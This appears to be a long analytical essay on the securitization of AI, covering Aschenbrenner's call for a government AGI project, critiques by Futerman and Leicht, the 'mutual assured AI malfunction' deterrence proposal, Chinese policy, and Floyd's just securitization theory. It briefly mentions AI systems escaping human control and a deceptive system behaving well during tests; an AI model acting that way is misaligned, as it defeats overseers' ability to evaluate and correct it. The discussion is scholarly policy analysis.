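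The remedy in *IV. The Project* is for the American government to take charge of AGI, which Aschenbrenner expects by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The United States would aim for a lead of about two years and use part of it to make AI safe. Once it was clearly winning, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits with China and not interfere in its affairs, if China accepted limits on its AI.

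This is a complete securitizing move. It has a point of no return, because Aschenbrenner thinks a country that is months behind could stay behind for good. He also worries about humanity. He says the greatest existential risk from AGI is that it will help people develop new means of mass death, and in *V. Parting Thoughts* he admits that people cannot yet fully control what they are building. He thinks an American victory is the best protection against both dangers, since a close race would leave no time for caution. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country that secretly broke it could win everything.

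### Futerman's critique

Gideon Futerman, a researcher at Oxford who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, published a reply in July 2024 that drew on Sears's dissertation. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and 6 of "humanity". He found that only one of the seven uses of "existential" clearly meant a risk from AGI to humanity, while three described a race with China. He concluded that Aschenbrenner had made the nation the referent object and China the threat. Humanity securitization would have meant presenting superintelligence itself as the threat.

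The word counts are weak evidence, partly because Aschenbrenner often writes "mankind", which a search for "humanity" misses. But Futerman's reading does not depend on them. Aschenbrenner ends with three principles: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "We need to not screw it up." Every danger to humanity comes under the third.

Futerman's more serious charge is that the essay helps to create the race it describes. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that a government project is coming whether anyone likes it or not. Futerman replies that officials would only approve such a project if they believed national survival depended on it, and that the essay encourages this belief. He thought that without it, nobody would be willing to pay the enormous cost of AGI, perhaps for a long time, and a pause would be much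 easier to accept. His view about the cost has not held up well, because private investors have financed most of the progress since then without a government project.

Futerman also warns of the pre-emptive attack that *The Manhattan Trap* later described. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this danger, since he expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. Futerman also doubts that security officials would ever use their lead for safety. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and in the Cold War the United States raced to close a "missile gap" that did not exist.

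Futerman wants experts to persuade the great powers that superintelligence endangers all of them, as scientists did with some success for the ozone hole and nuclear winter. He thinks conditions are better than in 1946, when the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb that the United States already had. Nobody has superintelligence yet, and neither side can be sure of winning a race to it. Restrictions on AI development would also affect far fewer people than measures against climate change. And AI companies would find it hard to deny a danger that their own leaders have publicly acknowledged.

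He is less fair when he says that Aschenbrenner gives no real argument against a pause, because Aschenbrenner does give one, mostly in a footnote. The arms control treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained little. An agreement on AI would be much less stable if a few months of secret work could give the cheater a decisive advantage.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Futerman and Corin Katzke, answers this by describing the race as a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government most wants to race while the other holds back, so it will cheat even if it trusts the other side. In a trust dilemma, each most wants both to hold back, and races only because it fears that the other will. Inspections can remove that fear but not a wish to cheat. Which description fits AI depends on whether a country that raced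 alone could expect to control its superintelligence and avoid an attack while building it. Aschenbrenner is much more confident of this than Futerman and Katzke.

### Replies to Futerman

One reader of Futerman's critique suggested that military and economic incentives might matter at least as much as rhetoric. Futerman had accepted that material facts make an issue easier or harder to securitize, but he held that speech was decisive.

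Some evidence suggests that the essay had influence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that favours much tighter security at AI companies, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream. Later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes. But people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before the essay, and the commission studies competition with China, so it might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

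Another reader asked what the alternative was if neither great power cooperation nor a pause was likely, and suggested that national security officials might at least be able to influence Republicans. Futerman answered that technical standards, tests and legal duties did not require securitization of any kind, and that pessimism about cooperation did not justify choosing a strategy with such a poor record.

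A reader also objected to Futerman's claim that national securitization was dangerous "definitionally", which relied on how Sears defines macrosecuritization failure. The reader pointed out that a definition cannot prove facts about the world. Futerman agreed that he had worded this poorly, and said he could imagine macrosecuritization failing while states still acted effectively. His argument therefore depends on Sears's historical cases.

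The most useful reply was about a technical assumption. Aschenbrenner seems to think that about six more months at the critical moment could be enough to make superintelligence safe. Anyone who agrees has good reason to worry about China's progress, but a two-year lead is worth very little to someone who thinks making it safe could take decades.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, whose center organised the 2023 extinction statement, also turned to the language of national security. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company with a defence contract. They argue that national security offers the most effective framework for dealing with AI, and they name three threats: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control.

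*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. A state that tries to build superintelligence first could lose control of the system and endanger every other state, or keep control and dominate them. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. The paper describes possible attacks that escalate from spying and covert tampering to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. It argues that this situation already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide and even harder to defend.

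Hendrycks and colleagues reject a project like Aschenbrenner's because satellites would detect it and China would not wait for the result. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. They fear that a race could lead officials to accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control of AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

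*Superintelligence Strategy* tries to use each state's concern for itself to achieve restraint, which is the aim of humanity securitization. In practice, it has much in common with the draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Both include inspections and allow attacks on data centres if other measures fail, though the treaty does so on behalf of humanity and the strategy on behalf of each nation.

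*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI development without stopping it. If developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Deterrence also requires governments to recognise dangerous projects, and a frightened government might attack a harmless data centre by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly for this reason, and they do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

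### A self-fulfilling prophecy?

Anton Leicht published *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* in March 2025, a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. He objected to an assumption that the strategy shares with Aschenbrenner's essay, that security agencies will soon play a leading part in AI. Leicht uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School, to mean any shift of AI, or of decisions about it, from civilian and commercial hands to the national security world.

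He thought people had reasons to predict this shift whether or not it was coming. Established AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out newcomers. Defence firms wanted contracts, and safety advocates wanted Republicans who would not regulate a commercial product to listen to them. Other people would then adjust their proposals to fit the policy they expected, which would help bring it about.

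*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how thoroughly AI companies adopted the language of national security when the government asked for advice on its AI plans. But not all of them wanted a larger role for the state. Amazon, for example, argued that open markets served national security best. Appeals to national survival can therefore be used to argue for fewer rules as well as for emergency powers.

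Leicht's evidence that securitization was not inevitable has aged unevenly.

| Leicht's view in March 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI has little military value compared with its economic effects | The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's models badly enough to threaten the company with a wartime law |
| President Trump presents AI as a civilian matter | He has told security agencies to form closer partnerships with AI companies and guard their models |
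| The governing coalition has little appetite for interfering with AI companies | The administration has put export controls on two Anthropic models and, according to CNBC's sources, dictates who gets access to new ones |
| Private money and competition make a state takeover unnecessary | Private companies still build and own the leading models |

The political barriers turned out to be much weaker than Leicht expected, but the commercial ones have mostly held. This fits with *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, which argues that if AGI is an input to thousands of products, a government can keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole industry. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project runs to 2028, so it could still come true.

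Leicht said that people could still prevent securitization, though he allowed that a shock might overcome the barriers. It is harder to know whether the predictions helped to cause what followed. They came before the government's actions, as Leicht would expect. But AI models had also become much better at hacking by 2026, and officials gave this as a reason for acting. Aschenbrenner had written that a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems, would change minds in Washington. These events are consistent with either a self-fulfilling prophecy or an accurate forecast, and telling them apart would require evidence of what persuaded the officials.

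Leicht was also too confident that securitization is irreversible. Trump ended Biden's reporting rules for AI companies as soon as he returned to office. Secret programmes and large defence contracts would probably be harder to undo.

### China

China is the main threat in *Situational Awareness*, but Chinese officials have security worries of their own. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Long-standing anxiety about technological weakness, and the government's concern for its own survival, made this easier. Chinese leaders mainly wanted these groups' help, whereas leaders in the Copenhagen School's usual examples want permission to break the rules. Zeng warns that the policy could turn China's AI industry inward and damage its ambition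 to lead the world.

Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials worry about falling behind, and also about ideology and the security of the regime. The worry about ideology and the regime had no close American equivalent. Officials regulated generative AI to keep the country stable while they promoted Chinese models. The success of one Chinese model, DeepSeek, then alarmed the United States. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself looks threatening to another. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, similarly concludes that securitization largely drives the talk of a new cold war over AI.

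Chinese views of military AI are less aggressive than Aschenbrenner's essay might suggest. Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, found considerable admiration for American leadership and more interest in catching up with the United States than in overtaking it. But this would not reassure Aschenbrenner, who worried about what China would do once its leaders understood what AGI could bring them.

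Leicht had also argued that the Communist Party was no more involved with AI companies than with car makers. But according to *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025), central control has tightened since 2022. Before that, local governments had put economic growth ahead of Beijing's security aims. China had planned to produce 70% of the semiconductors it needed by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put the figure at 30%. American export bans helped convince planners that subsidies and local initiative were not enough. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly criticised local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries. Most of this evidence is about chips and infrastructure, so the party may still have given AI labs as much freedom as Leicht thought.

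Bartley's account supports Futerman better than any count of words does. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) treats American export controls on chips, limits on Chinese investment, and limits on visas for Chinese researchers as successful securitization. If Bartley is right, these measures led Beijing to securitize AI further. They were meant to slow China down, and may have done so, but they also gave it a stronger reason to compete.

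Governments may mean different things even when they use the same words. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed official texts from China, the United States and the European Union to find which terms appeared within fifteen words of each other more often than chance would predict. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability". In the American texts, "safety" was associated with "robustness" and "reliability", and in the European texts with "health". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things.

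Part of the contrast may come from the sample, which mixes laws, executive orders and diplomatic statements, and from comparing a Chinese word with a narrower English one. Negotiators should still take the problem seriously, because a Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may be thinking of what chatbots tell the public, while a scientist who signed the extinction statement is thinking of whether anyone can control the AI.

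### When national measures protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are less pessimistic than Futerman about national securitization. They borrow Buzan and Wæver's idea that security claims at different levels can support or oppose one another, depending on whether states see a common threat or see each other as the threat. A government that fears terrorists with biological weapons might tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders or make AI companies limit what their models can do in biology. These measures would be meant to protect its own citizens, but they would also protect other countries by helping to prevent the creation of a pathogen that could spread across borders.

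Even measures against a rival can have this effect. The United States might require companies to protect their model weights so that China cannot copy them. This would also make the weights harder for terrorists to steal and might slow the spread of dangerous abilities. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that governments can act alone more easily than they can negotiate, so national measures may prepare the way for international ones. They cite the American decision to give up biological weapons before the convention that banned them, although the secret Soviet programme makes this a weaker example than they suggest.

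They also describe how national and global security can conflict. Governments that want a military advantage will develop AI for war, spend more on the race and take less care. In the worst case, one power might bomb another's data centres to keep it from getting too far ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

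Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore treat the choice of referent object as less important than what officials fear and what they do about it. A government has reason to adopt safeguards if it mainly fears what AI could do to its people, but to hurry if it mainly fears losing to a rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

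This answers Futerman only in part. He accepts that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights are useful, but thinks governments can adopt them through ordinary politics. If he is right, governments could get these benefits without encouraging a race. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would probably agree, since they prefer ordinary politics in the long run. National securitization is worth its risks only if governments would otherwise do too little or act too late.

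American policy in 2026 included both kinds of measure. The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Anthropic's models could give rivals a reason to drop their own limits. The June export controls, by contrast, led Anthropic to withdraw two capable models. If those models would have helped criminals more than people defending computer systems, the controls protected foreigners as well as Americans.

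## What can exceptional measures damage, and when are they justified?

Exceptional measures can do more harm than the danger they address, even when that danger is real. Most securitization scholars have written mainly about the harm. Rita Floyd accepts much of what they say but has also proposed criteria for deciding when the harm is worth it. Her criteria are general enough to apply to an enforced ban on superintelligence.

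### What emergency powers have done

Floyd's *The Morality of Security* (2019) begins with two events in Britain. In May 2013, two men murdered Lee Rigby, an off-duty soldier, in London. Critics asked why the security services, which had known about both men for years, had not stopped them. Two weeks later, newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had leaked about mass surveillance of emails and online chats, and people complained that the agencies were doing too much.

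Floyd thinks the public is right to be wary when a government treats an issue as an emergency, because it may violate rights, give the police more power and cast suspicion on whole groups of people. Floyd quotes the criminologist Lucia Zedner, who compares security to a fire engine that rushes to prevent a catastrophe "even if it risks running people down on the way to the fire". In 2005 police in London shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician on his way to work, because they wrongly suspected him of terrorism.

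Speed also leaves little time for debate. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without prosecution, 45 days after the attacks of September 11. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, give this example but think nuclear weapons are a better guide to what governments do when survival is at stake. The threat of sudden war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up the telephone and seventy million people would be dead in twenty-five minutes. The same threat justified new levels of military secrecy, which weakened democratic control and may have done little to stop the weapons from spreading, since Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy.

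Measures can also outlast the emergency. In a journal symposium by Floyd, Loader and colleagues on Floyd's book, the law professor Fiona de Londras gives an example. Seventeen days after September 11, the United Nations Security Council ordered every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism. These changes were meant to be permanent. The council also set up counter-terrorism bodies with time-limited mandates, which it has always renewed. De Londras doubts that anyone could now undo the system, because so many institutions depend on it.

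Emergency powers may even make a disaster worse. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disaster's size and severity. They blame a "Stomp Reflex", the tendency of governments to use a crisis to reassert their authority. The study is weak evidence for this, since a government may use more emergency powers because its response is already failing. The examples from nuclear policy and counter-terrorism are stronger because they show who gained power and how long they kept it.

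### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom makes the best-known argument that a technology might require drastic measures in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck.

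Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might ban nuclear physics, but somebody would still work out how to make the bomb. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, because in the other version society collapses into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

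The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve its worst coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He chose a threshold well short of extinction because a disaster of that size might already be bad enough to justify drastic measures despite reasonable objections.

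Bostrom then asks what would protect people against black balls in general. He thinks states would need extremely effective preventive policing to protect against individuals. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He thinks the world would also need global governance strong enough to stop states from using black-ball technologies or racing to build them.

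He regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The more likely it is to be true, the more reason there is to strengthen surveillance and global governance. He warns that surveillance could protect despots and enforce conformity, and that a bad world government might never let anyone try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. For some technologies he suggests much narrower measures, such as letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling the machines that make it.

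Bostrom's argument about timing is harder to dismiss as a thought experiment. Governments could wait until a black ball appears before building a surveillance system, but he doubts they would have enough time, because the system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. He therefore considers building it early and leaving it mostly unused, with safeguards such as requiring several independent bodies to approve each use. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since somebody could later switch the system on.

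Bostrom mentions AI as one technology that might give states a strong incentive to strike first. In that case, he says, a state's surveillance of its own citizens may not help and could worsen conflict between states. His argument for the freedom tag therefore does not carry over easily to superintelligence. As long as building superintelligence takes large data centres, inspectors could monitor buildings and chips instead of individuals. The case for monitoring individuals would be stronger if people could build it on ordinary computers.

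### Cremer and Kemp's democratic objection

Cremer and Kemp call preventive policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution". That goes further than his article, which offers no overall judgement. But their complaint about how he presented the idea is reasonable. In a box of policy implications at the front of the article, he writes that a general defence against technologies like the easy bomb would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". An aspiring autocrat would ignore the article's qualifications, and an official who read only the box would miss most of them.

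They also doubt that such measures would work. They say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. And the armed forces, powerful states and technology companies that would run the system often create the danger themselves.

They propose instead that ordinary people decide which risks to take, through elections, surveys and assemblies in which citizens study a question before voting on it. They argue that everyone has a stake in humanity's future, that diverse groups can solve problems better than small groups of experts, and that voters are unlikely to accept policies that could kill many of them. Citizens' assemblies on climate change, for instance, have recommended far-reaching measures.

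This argument is compatible with bans. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers on existential risk dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly. They cite a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed further research. A ban on superintelligence that citizens had debated and approved could satisfy them better than a secret licensing system.

Democratic approval alone doesn't make a measure safe, however. Congress passed the Patriot Act, and a majority can vote to place the burden on a minority or on foreigners. Voters in one country also can't consent on behalf of people elsewhere whose data centres their government might attack. Cremer and Kemp's proposal is better at exposing bad measures than at producing a quick answer, which is a drawback if Bostrom is right that there may be little time to act.

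### Liability and ordinary safety rules

Exceptional treatment can also help the companies that create a danger. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, use "AI exceptionalism" for the belief that AI is so new that it needs its own forms of governance, including "liability waivers, and deferred accountability". They argue, for example, that talk of "rogue" agents after the break-in at Hugging Face turned OpenAI's security failures into a story about unpredictable machines, when the usual questions about negligence and product safety would have been enough. They also warn that strict licensing could protect the largest companies from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply.

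The danger Luccioni and LaCroix describe is real, but companies have not escaped ordinary law altogether. California is suing OpenAI over the break-in, and in 2024 Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. Liability has a more basic limit when the harm is very large, because it makes companies pay after an accident. No company could pay for the collapse of civilisation, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue.

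Governments deal with this in other industries by checking products beforehand. A drug company must show regulators trial results before it can sell a new medicine. Aviation authorities certify new aircraft types, license pilots and investigate crashes. These rules are strict, but they are public, companies can challenge them, and nobody has to declare an emergency to apply them. Governments can therefore test AI models, license their developers and require accident reports through ordinary politics. The unpublished American framework of 2026 was unusual more for how officials ran it than for their wish to test models before release.

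The comparison with aircraft is weaker for superintelligence. Regulators know a great deal about why aircraft crash, but there is no accepted test for whether a superintelligence would be safe. A regulator who demanded the same level of proof might have to refuse every application, and a licensing law would then work as a ban.

Doing too little can also harm people. Floyd wrote her symposium reply when Covid-19 had killed more than five million people, and she thought the success of lockdowns suggested that emergency measures are sometimes permissible and perhaps required. A late 2025 essay in New Humanist is mostly about the dangers of panic, but it also gives an example of doing too little. In 2024, California legislators tried to make large AI companies reduce the risk of catastrophic harm, and industry lobbying helped defeat the bill. Ordinary politics lets citizens scrutinise a measure,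 but it also lets people with money delay it.

### Just securitization theory

Floyd models her theory on just war theory, a centuries-old attempt to limit when people may go to war and what they may do in it. Both war and securitization involve harm that people would normally forbid. The summary in Floyd, Loader and colleagues' *The morality of security* (2022) lists eleven criteria.

| Stage | Criterion | Requirement |
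|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | An objective existential threat, with a sufficiently high probability |
| | Just referent | The referent object meets basic human needs, or consists of human beings |
| | Right intention | The securitizing actor sincerely means to protect that referent object |
| | Proportionality | The expected good is greater than the expected harm |
| | Chance of success | Securitization is more likely to work than less harmful options |
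| Conduct | Proportionality | The measures are appropriate and aim only at the threat |
| | Necessity | They are effective and do as little harm as possible |
| | Discrimination | Officials respect a limited set of human rights |
| Ending | Timing | The measures end once the threat is gone, or at once if they were unjust |
| | Action | The government ideally announces the end and stops the measures immediately |
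| | Long-term aim | It repairs damage so that the emergency does not return |

Securitization is permissible when it meets the five starting criteria, but a government may still decide against it. Floyd compares this with family size, since British law allows her to have six children but does not require her to. A government does have a duty to end the measures when the time comes. Floyd's standard is so high that she accepts there may never have been a real securitization that met it.

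Floyd's theory doesn't restrict who has the authority to act, because she wants it to cover campaigners and other groups as well as states. Her criteria for intention and for the referent object (what is being protected) are meant to exclude people who are only protecting themselves. A state must be democratic to be a referent object in its own right, since she counts autonomy among basic human needs. The Chinese government could therefore justly act to protect Chinese people from AI, but not to protect the Communist Party's rule.

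### A ban on superintelligence under Floyd's criteria

The draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the most detailed proposal for an enforced ban, so it makes a good test.

The *just reason* criterion requires the threat to be real and likely enough, but Floyd's summary gives no minimum probability. In a 2023 survey reported by New Humanist, AI experts' median estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligence would kill or permanently disempower humanity within a century. Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% without strong regulation, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought extinction less likely than an asteroid strike. The ban fails this criterion if LeCun is right, making the remaining criteria irrelevant, but very probably passes if Hinton is right, since few people would call a one-in-ten chance of extinction too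 low. Floyd's definition of an existential threat also covers more than death, so a superintelligence that kept everyone alive but permanently took away their control over their lives could count.

The just referent criterion is the easiest to meet, because Floyd regards human beings as valuable in themselves. She does not need to settle who may speak for humanity, but a government that bans superintelligence only to preserve its own power would be protecting that power rather than humanity.

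Right intention requires sincerity, which is difficult to judge from outside. A company might support a ban because it is losing the race, and a government might want inspectors to hold back its rival while it secretly continues its own work. The best evidence would be whether the ban's supporters accept the same limits themselves. Baruch's 1946 plan for atomic energy failed this test because the United States would have kept its bombs until international controls were in place.

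*Proportionality.* Floyd counts only protection from the threat in favour of securitization, so supporters of a ban can't add the jobs it might save. If a ban reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the roughly eight billion people alive, on average. But if enforcing it added eight percentage points to the chance of a war that killed a billion people, the expected deaths would cancel out this benefit. The ban would also delay any cures that a safe superintelligence might have found. Whether a ban is proportionate therefore depends on how much it would reduce the risk and how likely enforcement is to start a war, and experts disagree widely about both.

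Whether a measure is proportionate also depends on whose lives count. In earlier work, which Cremer and Kemp quote, Bostrom argued that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives, because so many people could live in the future. On that view, almost any ban, however brutal, would be proportionate. Proportionality can limit governments only if they give much more weight to people who are alive now or refuse to rely on such uncertain numbers.

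*Chance of success.* Jessica Wolfendale, a philosopher who contributed to the symposium, objected that this criterion would condemn slave uprisings that had almost no hope of winning. Floyd replied that securitization needs only a better chance than ordinary politics or doing nothing, even if that chance is poor. The ban's supporters therefore have to show that it would do better than testing, licensing and liability, but not that it would probably work. Whether it would do better depends on whether developers can learn to make superintelligence safe under ordinary regulation, and on whether the great powers would join a ban. A ban in one country might only let a less careful country build superintelligence first.

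The draft treaty fits the rules on conduct less well. Its limit on training runs is one hundredth of the size at which Biden's order required companies to report them, and it would stop many systems that nobody considers superintelligent. The limit targets only the threat if better algorithms could soon make runs of that size dangerous. Otherwise, it is much too broad. Necessity would require states to try inspections and sanctions before force, and the treaty mostly follows that order. The bans on teaching and publishing research, and the tracking of former researchers, would restrict free speech and privacy. Whether this violates Floyd's rule on discrimination depends on which rights are in her limited set, which the symposium does not list.

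The treaty has no end date. Floyd's rule requires governments to lift the measures when the threat is gone, but people would still know how to build superintelligence, so the threat might never go away. Her theory would then allow a permanent emergency. The Statement on Superintelligence does better because it names conditions for lifting the prohibition. The treaty could also name conditions, and it could include regular votes on whether to continue. Governments would also owe something to researchers whose careers they had ended.

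A narrower ban would be easier to justify. If it covered only the largest training runs, left research and teaching alone, and relied on sanctions, it would do much less harm and so require less certainty about the threat. It might also be easier to evade. The draft treaty is so strict because its drafters think a weaker one would fail.

### When securitization becomes a duty

Floyd's next book, *The Duty to Secure* (2024), is about when actors must securitize a threat. According to BISA's *Author meets critics* (2024), a conference programme entry, the book starts from states' duty to provide security for their own people, then covers whether international organisations and other groups can have such a duty and whether they can owe it to people in other countries. The answers affect NATO's promise of mutual defence and the "responsibility to protect" people from mass atrocities, both of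 which cover only a narrow range of threats.

In the symposium, Floyd argues that securitization becomes obligatory when ordinary politics has failed to deal with the threat and the other relevant criteria are met. By this rule, governments probably have no duty to ban superintelligence yet, because they have hardly tried binding safety rules. But waiting for ordinary politics to fail is a poor test for extinction, since the failure might be the catastrophe itself. Governments would have to predict that ordinary politics would fail, and that prediction would be uncertain.

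### Objections from Loader and Roe

Ian Loader, a criminologist, doubts that officials would apply Floyd's criteria when it mattered. The criteria require them to collect evidence and compare possible futures, but securitizing an issue means claiming that there is no time. Officials may also deny that they are securitizing anything. Stuart Russell described the prohibition he signed as "not a ban" in the usual sense, which shows how easily this could happen with AI.

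Floyd takes the point about time more seriously than the point about denial. She replies that governments often have some time. In Britain, a fortnight passed between Boris Johnson's first advice that people with coronavirus symptoms should stay at home and the legal start of lockdown. Deliberation was possible during that fortnight, although the virus kept spreading. She adds that just war theory has given the public a language for holding leaders to account, even though leaders also abuse it. The objection about time is weaker for a ban that people have been debating for years than for a decision to bomb a data centre next week. Governments could apply the criteria to a ban now and write the results into the rules.

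Loader also thinks limiting securitization is not enough. He wants democratic institutions that can handle threats well, so fewer people feel the need for emergency powers. Floyd agrees that institutions matter. For AI, this is an argument for giving ordinary regulators enough staff and expertise before a crisis.

Paul Roe, a security scholar, objects that Floyd should look for the exception in how decisions are made, not in the harm the measures do. For the Copenhagen School, he says, securitization is bad because people make decisions quickly and with little debate. A parliament can debate a harmful law for months, so defining securitization by harm does not clearly separate it from ordinary politics. Floyd answers that ordinary politics lacks the claim about a threat. Her answer does not fully meet the objection, since Bernie Sanders made such a claim in support of a bill that is going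 through Congress in the usual way.

Roe's other objection is that security need not mean eliminating an enemy. When young people in a city commit burglaries, the police can arrest them, residents can buy alarms, or the council can open youth centres that help them find work. Roe calls these elimination, management and transformation, and thinks Floyd's theory covers only elimination. Inspectors enforcing a ban would spend most of their time on management, such as counting chips and checking training runs. Floyd concedes that such measures need an ethics too. She suggests it would put more emphasis on fair procedures and public consent, which would bring it close to Cremer and Kemp's position.

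### Acting before anyone can be sure

The most difficult objection to justifying exceptional measures over AI is that nobody may be able to confirm the threat in time. In *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, a master's thesis that Roe supervised, Rataj (2022) argues that Floyd's distinction between real and perceived threats is too hard to apply. To judge whether another actor is a real threat, Floyd would examine its intentions and capabilities, partly by comparing what the actor says with what it does. But a frightened state and an aggressive one may both build up weapons, and outsiders often can't measure what either has. If a government mistakes a frightened state for an aggressive one, its response may start a conflict.

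Superintelligence makes this harder. Nobody can inspect the intentions of a system that does not exist, and a deceptive one would have reason to behave well during tests. Governments must also guess what their rivals are building. Bostrom points out that clear proof of a danger could come very shortly before the last chance to prevent it, or too late.

Floyd wrote her symposium reply before Rataj's thesis, but her theory contains a partial answer. She says people should use the evidence available to them to judge whether forceful defence is permissible, and she applies this to the chance of success. But her first criterion requires an objective threat. If this means the threat must turn out to be real, a government can't know beforehand whether it is allowed to act. If good evidence is enough, a government could be justified in acting and still be wrong about the threat, and much would depend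 on who checks the evidence, as it did over Iraq.

Rataj would rather examine how the decision is made: who makes the claim, what power they have and whether the audience can challenge them. This would help, because open argument exposes bad evidence. But the fairness of the process doesn't determine whether its conclusion about superintelligence is correct.

Floyd's reply to Roe suggests a more practical way to deal with the uncertainty. She says that more harmful measures need a higher threshold of justification. A rule that makes companies test their models and report accidents does little harm if the threat isn't real, and it produces evidence about whether it is, so governments can adopt the rule on fairly weak evidence. They would need much more evidence to close research fields, and more still to bomb another country's data centres.

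## Does the theory say that a securitized threat is unreal?

Securitization theory does not imply that a securitized threat is unreal. A scholar can apply the theory to an alleged threat without knowing whether the danger is real. But the theory's founders wrote some sentences that are easy to misread as denying that such threats are real, and both critics and followers have misread them. The misreading affects the debate about AI, because someone who calls the extinction warnings a securitizing move may seem to have shown that they are false.

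### What the founders wrote

The boldest wording is in Wæver's 1995 essay. He wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", and that when they speak of security, "the utterance itself is the act". Taken alone, these lines could mean that elites create dangers by talking about them.

The rest of Wæver's essay rules out the view that dangers exist only in speech. He notes that people rarely intend to damage the environment, and adds that this "does not make the threats any less serious". He also says that a country needs adequate military strength, and not only words, when a foreign army crosses its border. Elites create a "security problem" only in a technical sense, meaning an issue over which the state claims a special right to use whatever means it needs.

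This technical sense has odd results. Wæver speaks of "security" when there is a security problem and some response to it, and of "insecurity" when there is a security problem and no response. If nobody has raised a security problem, neither word applies. A town below a dam that is about to burst has no security problem in Wæver's sense if nobody suspects the danger, even though most of its people may drown.

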